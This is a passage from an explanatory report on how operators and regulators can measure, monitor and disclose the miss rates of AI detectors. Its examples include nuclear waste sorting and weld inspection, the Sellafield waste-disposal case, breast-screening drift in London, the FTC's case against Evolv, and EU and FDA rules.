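The description also does not mention a person checking the results. ONR's *Accelerating deployment of artificial intelligence in nuclear installations* (2025), the proposal that won funding for the sandbox, gave an operator's independent check of the AI's decisions as an example of how people and AI might work together. That check would have the same problem as the gamma detector if the operator saw only the items the model had picked out.

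The NDA estimates that autonomous sorting could save more than £400 million in storage and disposal costs if the industry developed and widely used it. The NDA is investing up to £9.5 million in Auto-SAS, a robotic sorting system for Oldbury. Tests without radioactive material run until August 2027, and a demonstration with real waste will follow.

### Five bags at Sellafield

A record of no misplaced waste is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a site can send waste down the wrong route without noticing. Sellafield did this in 2010 while using a conventional monitoring system, as described in the Court of Appeal's judgment in *R v Sellafield Limited* (2014).

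Sellafield wanted to separate ordinary rubbish, such as mop heads and office equipment, from radioactive waste. Workers first measured the surface of each bag with a handheld monitor. The bags then went through two larger monitors in turn. Each monitor had one detector head for radiation up to 20 microsieverts per hour and another for up to 100. The software multiplied the second head's reading by a conversion factor, which the manufacturer had set to zero on delivery. Nobody changed it, so any bag that gave off more than 20 microsieverts per hour registered as zero.

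The system therefore failed on the most radioactive bags, and the second monitor could not make up for the first because both had the same fault. The system began full operation in November 2009, and the first thousand bags went to landfill on 12 April 2010. A week later, during a training exercise, staff put through a bag that gave off 41 microsieverts per hour, and the monitors classed it as ordinary rubbish. An operator happened to check the detailed report and saw the true figure.

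Five of about 5,000 bags were over the 20-microsievert level, and four of them had gone to the landfill. Until that exercise, the site's record would have shown no misplaced bags. ONR's *Sellafield fined after incorrect disposal of radioactive waste* (2013) reports that Sellafield recovered the bags and that nobody found any contamination left at the landfill. The company was fined £700,000.

Rechecking a random 10% of the 5,000 bags would have had only a 41% chance of including any of the five. A single bag of known radioactivity exposed the fault at once, and the prosecution argued that the same test during trials would have exposed it before the system went into use. Sellafield also had handheld readings on file for every bag, which could have served as an independent check, but nobody compared them with the results from the larger monitors.

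The companies in the 2026 sandbox want to match the manual process's record of zero misconsignments. Requiring zero has the problem Adelard identified with absolute targets, which is that an AI component will eventually miss them. To use the manual record as evidence, the companies would also need to show how many items it covers and how anyone would have noticed a mistake. A limit on misplaced items for the whole process, including the gamma check, would be easier to test and defend.

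### Advising on sludge

The third proposal is for radioactive sludge, which operators load into storage skips. A model would use video to track how the sludge's outline changes as it drops. Established formulas would then estimate how runny it is, and a qualified person would use that estimate to decide how much to put in the skip. Sellafield puts the potential saving at £100 million to £500 million.

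The preliminary target is to characterise at least two out of every three drops correctly. Nobody has achieved this yet because the companies still have to create the training data, probably by dropping materials of known consistency on a test rig. If the model were right about 80% of drops and its errors were independent, it would get at least two right in about 90% of sets of three. But drops of the same sludge in front of the same camera are likely to produce similar errors, so the operator may learn little more from three drops than from one. The operator's decision is a backup only if they can judge the sludge another way, such as by looking at it.

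### Defence in depth and the people behind it

ONR describes the weld and waste designs as parts of a larger system with defence in depth. In some of the proposals, other steps partly make up for the model's failures. But ONR's summary of the weld design does not name the safeguards that would catch a defect after the models have missed it. A pressure test might catch some of the nine defective welds in the example, but a weld with a small crack that grows over the years could pass the test.

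ONR also says that safety cases should consider how reliance on AI could affect workers' skills, awareness and safety culture in the short and long term. It considers this especially important where a person makes the final decision, or where losing the AI could affect safety because a person would have to step in. The weld radiographer makes the final decision, and would also have to step in if the plant had to keep working during a fault in the models. In the example, the radiographer reads about 730 flagged radiographs and 930 cleared ones, or a sixth of the original workload. Cutting the sample of cleared radiographs to 1% would save more time, but it would leave only about 93 to practise on, and these would include a missed defect in one batch out of ten.

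Companies should generally start with stricter controls while they are unsure how reliable a model is, and ONR accepts that they may relax some of these controls later. This is a reason to design in room for a full second check from the beginning. A sorting line with no space for a gamma detector on its low-level output would be expensive to change once its first results came in.

### What the top claims might look like

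The mock safety cases in the 2026 sandbox used the same main claims as Adelard's from 2023. For waste sorting, the top claim might be that at most 1 in 1,000 intermediate-level items goes to low-level disposal, and that the remaining risk is as low as reasonably practicable. The 1 in 1,000 limit is invented for illustration, and neither ONR nor the companies have proposed it.

| Supporting claim | Evidence |
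|---|---|
| A limit of 1 in 1,000 is safe enough | Analysis of the harm that a misplaced item could do to workers and at the disposal site |
| The model misses at most 25% of intermediate-level items | It finds 200 out of 250 in a test on this site's waste |
| A gamma measurement of all the waste that the model passes fails on at most 0.4% of the missed items | It detects all of 748 radioactive test objects in typical waste |
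| Both rates stay within these limits in use | Regular tests with known items, and a rule for when to stop the line |
| Further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth | Comparison with slower sorting, a second gamma measurement and sorting by hand |

The second and third claims together give the limit, since 0.25 × 0.004 is 0.001. Each claim has 95% confidence, so the confidence that both are true is at least 90%. The 748 test objects must include some that lie under other waste, because a buried item is harder for the camera to see and better shielded from the gamma detector. Without them, the test would miss the main reason both safeguards might fail on the same item.

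A company that followed the 2023 advice would assume that the model misses everything. This would be safe, but the gamma measurement would have to meet the limit alone, which would take 2,995 test objects instead of 748. If the company instead assumed that the model misses nothing, the gamma measurement would seem unnecessary. At the model's present performance, dropping it would send about 200 of every 1,000 intermediate-level items to low-level disposal.

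## What must be measured and disclosed once a detector is in use?

People find a detector's false alarms by checking each alarm, but normally nobody looks again at the items it clears, which include its misses. A company that relies on its ordinary work records will therefore know the false-alarm rate fairly well but very little about the miss rate. The miss rate in its safety case comes from tests done before the detector went into use, so the company has to search cleared items for misses to find out whether that figure still holds.

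### Four ways to find misses

The company can have someone recheck a random sample of the cleared items, as in the proposed weld inspection. This gives a fair estimate of how many defects the detector missed if the reviewer spots those in the sample, but misses are so rare among cleared items that the sample has to be large.

Testing the system on known defects takes far fewer items, because every item has a defect. The items have to go through the whole process, starting with the X-ray machine, because a network that doesn't learn in service always gives the same answer to the same image. Rerunning the original 246 radiographs would produce the same nine misses even if the factory's X-ray machine had since gone badly out of adjustment. Fresh radiographs of defective sample welds would reveal that problem, but they wouldn't reveal a kind of defect that nobody had thought to include.

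Some misses also come to light later, when a tumour grows or a weld leaks. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's screening software on old mammograms from 115,973 British women and followed their records for 39 months. The software flagged 91.3% of the cancers that the original screening found. When the researchers also counted cancers that appeared before or at the next screening, the figure fell to 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. Some of those later cancers were probably invisible or absent at the time, so 46% overstates the share of visible tumours that the software missed. But a hospital that counted only the cancers its own readers had found would have calculated a miss rate of 9% and not known about the rest. The drawback of waiting for outcomes is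 the delay, which was over three years here and could be decades for a weld.

The last option is to run a second method in parallel. *A Prospective Analysis of Screen Detected Cancers Recalled and Not Recalled* (Smith, Walker-Stabeler and colleagues, 2024) describes a breast-screening service in Birmingham that did this for eight months. The software read every case silently while two people read it as usual, and staff then reviewed the disagreements. The human readers recalled 416 women, and the 78 who had cancer provided known cases to test the software against.

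Suppose the second method finds 80 defects and the detector flagged 72 of them. The detector's estimated miss rate is 8 out of 80, or 10%. If both methods miss another 20 defects, and the detector found nothing that the second method missed, the true miss rate is 28 out of 100, or 28%. The second method, like a backup, should therefore work on a different principle from the detector, so that the two are less likely to miss the same defects.

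### How many cleared cases to recheck

In the factory where one weld in 100 is defective, the detector misses 5.3% of defects, and about one in 1,750 of the welds it clears is defective. To notice if the miss rate doubles, the company could recheck enough cleared welds to find nine misses on average at the normal rate, and treat 15 or more as a warning. Chance would produce a false warning about 4% of the time. If the miss rate had doubled, the average would be 18, and the company would get a warning about 79% of the time.

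Finding nine misses on average means rechecking 9/*q* cleared items, where *q* is the share of cleared items that are misses:

*q* = *pm* / (*pm* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)).

Here *p* is the prevalence of defects, *m* is the normal miss rate, and *f* is the false-alarm rate, which is 6.5% throughout the table.

| Prevalence | Normal miss rate | Cleared items to recheck |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3% | about 1,400 |
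| 1% | 5.3% | about 16,000 |
| 1% | 1% | about 83,000 |
| 0.1% | 5.3% | about 160,000 |
| 0.1% | 1% | about 840,000 |

So the better the detector and the rarer its target, the harder it is to tell when the detector has got worse. If the factory rechecks a random 10% of its cleared welds, it needs about 170,000 welds to reach 16,000 rechecks. Across those welds, a detector whose miss rate had doubled would miss about 180 defects instead of 90. These figures also assume that the reviewer finds every defect in the sample.

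The same test needs about 170 sample welds if their defects are already known, since 5.3% of 170 is nine. This is a strong reason to use such samples, as long as their defects resemble those that occur in practice.

Counting alarms takes almost no effort, but it reveals only some problems. The detector normally raises about 740 alarms per 10,000 welds, nearly all of them false. If its miss rate doubles and nothing else changes, that number falls by five, which is far too little to notice. A change that shifts all the scores, such as a fault in the X-ray machine, would change the number of alarms much more.

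### Drift in London's breast screening

Drift is a change over time in the inputs or the setting that makes earlier test results unreliable. Kelly and colleagues found a clear case of it when they ran Google's software at 12 screening sites in London between November 2023 and February 2024. The software ran silently, so it did not affect anyone's care. They had used historical data, mostly from 2016, to choose a threshold for each of the two screening services.

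After about two weeks, the software was flagging 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers were recalling 3.8% and 5.3%. It was too early to know which women had cancer, so the researchers used these rates in place of accuracy. Their target was for the software to flag at most two percentage points more women than the first reader. After they raised the threshold, the software flagged 6.7% at the first service and 10% at the second, against 4.7% for the human readers at both. The first service had just reached the target, but the second was still well above it.

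The network still ranked the images well. About 98% of the time, it scored a breast with cancer higher than one without, the same as on the older data, but the threshold was in the wrong place. One likely cause was a newer model of X-ray machine. In the older data, the software had flagged 10.9% of women imaged on that model, compared with 6.3% of those imaged on its predecessor. Human readers had also become more selective since 2016, and the mix of cases had changed.

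The researchers noticed this drift because it produced more alarms. Drift in the other direction would have produced fewer alarms, and without a count of missed detections, that would look like an improvement.

Upgrading other equipment can have the same effect. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings That May Affect the Output* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which new image-processing software on the X-ray machines changed the sharpness of the images in a way that people could hardly see. The AI then recalled about four times as many cases, until its operators reset the threshold. The audit itself covered 498 British mammography machines and found seven models, each running between two and seven versions of its control software. A threshold tuned for one machine may therefore be wrong for another in the same clinic. *AI performance varies considerably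 across mammography devices* reports that setting a separate threshold for each type of machine cut the number of flagged mammograms by nearly a third.

A reset based on the alarm rate is only a guess about how many cancers the detector misses. Kelly and colleagues estimate that a service needs 150 to 200 cancers in each patient group it wants to check to measure, within five percentage points, the share of cancers the detector finds. They estimate that this would take 10,000 to 15,000 examinations. But in their London study, which had 73 cancers in total, screening found cancer in only 0.79% of women. At that rate, it would take 19,000 to 25,000 examinations.

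### Which changes need a new test

Adelard says that any change to a network's training data or training process probably calls for complete revalidation, because even the order of the training examples can significantly affect the result. ONR says that not every change calls for complete revalidation, and asks companies to work out in advance how they will judge a change's impact. The two positions are compatible because ONR is also considering changes outside the network. For the weld detector, they might lead to rules like these.

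| Change | What to retest |
|---|---|
| Retraining, or a new version from the supplier | Everything, as for a new detector |
| New X-ray machine or image-processing software | The detector and its threshold, on fresh images from the new set-up |
| New threshold only | Both error rates, recalculated from the scores of recent cases whose true condition is known |
| New type of weld, or a new site | The whole safety case, starting with whether the old test data are still relevant |
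| New duties for the reviewer | How many of the detector's misses the reviewer catches |

Updates to detectors are common. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* notes that approved mammography models get them regularly. The supplier may want to decide which updates matter, but ONR holds the company that runs the nuclear site legally accountable, whatever its contract says. The contract must therefore require the supplier to report every update and provide enough evidence to assess it, though the supplier may want to keep its data secret. Adelard adds that the operator must plan how it will detect changes. In a hospital, that means telling whoever approves an X-ray upgrade that a detector depends on those images.

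Test evidence can also go out of date gradually, without any single change. In the stop-sign example from Kläs and colleagues, the chance of meeting conditions outside the test grows with time, and the calculation counts every such case as a failure. Suppose those conditions make up 0.05% of cases in the first year and rise by 0.05 percentage points each year (an invented rate). In the fourth year they reach 0.2%, the highest failure rate the target allows, so even a detector that never failed in the tested conditions would only just meet the target. A safety case can use such an estimate to set a date for the next full test.

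### Relaxing controls in stages

ONR advises starting with strict controls and easing them later, but its advice doesn't specify how much evidence is enough to ease them. For the weld detector, the company could start by having radiographers read every image without seeing the detector's answer. Ten thousand welds would contain about 100 defects. If the radiographers found them all, the company could claim 90% detection at 95% confidence only if the detector missed no more than four. A detector with a true miss rate of 5.3% would pass that test only 38% of the time, so the company should expect to have several batches read in full.

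In a second stage, radiographers could read every cleared image knowing that the detector had cleared it, and the company could plant defects to measure how many misses they catch. The company would move to reading only a sample after this stage. ONR also sees early operation as a chance to measure both kinds of error, provided that the system can fail safely.

#### The trap in a clean record

Suppose the company skips these stages and rechecks only 1% of the cleared welds, with a reviewer who finds 90% of the defects in the sample. Over 100,000 welds, the detector misses about 53 defects, but the reviewer has a 62% chance of finding none of them. If the detector's miss rate were twice as high, the reviewer would still have a 38% chance of finding none. If managers stopped rechecking because the reviewer had found nothing, they would not learn of any missed defects, at least until a weld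 failed.

The length of a clean record matters much less than how thoroughly people checked for misses. A simple test is to calculate how many misses the review would have found, on average, if the detector had missed defects at the highest acceptable rate. If the expected number is three, a detector at that rate would have only a 5% chance of producing a clean record. With a limit of 10% misses, the 1% sample needs about 330,000 welds to reach three expected misses, while a 10% sample needs about 33,000. Until then, the absence of known misses is not a good reason to relax any precautions.

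### When to restore controls or stop

The company should write down its rules for going back before it relaxes any control, because once the savings have started there will be pressure to explain each miss away. For the weld detector, reasonable rules would be:

- After any confirmed miss, find the cause and reread all cleared images that might share it, such as those from the same machine.
- Return to reading every image if alarms fall below about 685 or rise above about 790 per 10,000 welds, which chance alone would rarely cause, until someone explains the change.
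- Do the same if the detector misses 15 or more of 170 known defects, or if anyone changes the network or the X-ray equipment without a retest.
- Stop using the detector if the backup can no longer keep the risk within the limit in the safety case, or if there are too few radiographers to go back to full reading.

Acting promptly on the numbers matters more than their exact values. Restoring a control by mistake adds some reading time, but leaving it relaxed by mistake can put defective welds into service. Whoever decides whether to restore a control should not also be responsible for keeping production on schedule.

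### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 puts its main duties on providers of "high-risk" systems, which include AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products. Article 15 requires these systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy throughout their life. The provider must state that level in the instructions, along with the metrics used to measure it. The systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors, which may involve backup plans.

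Article 14, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, requires the provider to supply the system in a way that lets the people overseeing it understand its limits, monitor it and stay aware of automation bias. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime (Springlex, *Article 72*, 2024).

These rules have little force yet for makers of high-risk detectors. In July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards were late (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in listed fields such as biometrics, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain Articles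 14 and 15. Article 72 is in a later chapter, but under it providers must monitor their compliance with the postponed requirements, so it can have little effect until those requirements apply.

The same regulation narrowed the definition of a safety component, so that an AI system counts only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. The definition excludes systems meant solely for efficiency, convenience or quality control unrelated to safety. If two companies sold similar weld detectors, one to prevent leaks and the other to speed up inspection, the second company could argue that the high-risk rules do not apply to its detector.

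The duty on automation bias is also weak. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and working conditions as causes of the bias. In the experiments, explaining the errors to Skitka's students did not reduce the number of events they missed when the aid was silent, which supports this criticism. An operator could warn its inspectors about automation bias and still not know how many of the detector's misses they catch.

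### What the US Food and Drug Administration asks for

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must authorise many AI-enabled medical devices before they are sold. Its guidance on "predetermined change control plans", finalised in December 2024, covers updates to these devices. In its application, a manufacturer can describe the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. This way, the manufacturer and the FDA settle the retesting requirements before anyone is waiting for the update.

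A separate FDA draft guidance from January 2025 covers the whole life of AI-enabled devices, including plans for monitoring their performance after sale. FDA guidance is not legally binding. Neither document sets one acceptable miss rate for all detectors; the agency judges each device by its intended use.

### The case against Evolv

The US Federal Trade Commission polices deceptive advertising, including claims about detectors. It accused Evolv of deceptively marketing its scanners, which check people for weapons at school entrances. The company settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and a federal court in Massachusetts approved the settlement on 5 December 2024.

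The order in the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) bars Evolv from making misleading claims about its products' ability to detect weapons or ignore harmless items. The ban also covers claims about false alarms, speed, labour costs, test results and the use of AI, including comparisons with metal detectors. Before making any such claim, Evolv must have reliable evidence that qualified people produced using methods their profession accepts.

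Evolv also had to let some schools cancel their contracts. It had to write to schools that had signed up between April 2022 and June 2023 and give them 60 days to decide. Those that cancelled would owe only the fees already due. The offer excluded schools or districts that had bought 15 or more scanners, had first run a pilot of at least 30 days, or had added scanners more than 45 days after they started using their first ones.

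These exclusions presumably rest on the assumption that such customers knew what they were buying. That is reasonable for false alarms, which a school would see every morning of a pilot, but much less so for misses, because a 30-day pilot at a school where hardly anyone brings a weapon would almost certainly reveal none.

The FTC order imposes no fine, and Evolv can still sell its scanners. Baltimore was still using them in January 2026, with alerts for roughly 30% of entries. Evolv had to report on its compliance after one year and must create records of complaints and advertisements for ten years. The order does not require it to publish a miss rate or reach any particular level of detection. Evolv can comply by making fewer claims, which would reduce exaggeration but might not give schools more information.

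### Who decides what error rate is acceptable

None of these rules sets a numerical standard. The EU requires "appropriate" accuracy, which depends on the system's purpose and the state of the art, according to the European Commission's *Recital 74*, and the Commission is supposed to encourage benchmarks for measuring it. The FTC's order covers whether Evolv's claims are true, not whether its scanners are good enough. British nuclear law requires risks to be as low as reasonably practicable and leaves the company to show what that means. The operator therefore has to set its own numerical standard by working back from the harm it is trying to prevent, using the prevalence in its own setting and its backup measures.

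A provider's declared accuracy is only a starting point, because a detector whose target is rare can miss most real cases and still have high overall accuracy. The operator needs the miss rate and false-alarm rate at the threshold it will use, the number of real cases each rate is based on, and the equipment and software version used to measure them.

It should then publish the same information about its own use of the detector, including how many cleared items it has rechecked. A factory that knows of no missed defects could have an excellent detector, or it could simply not be rechecking cleared items. Reporting that it rechecked 16,000 cleared welds and found nine defects is less flattering, but a regulator can use those figures to estimate how many cleared welds are defective.
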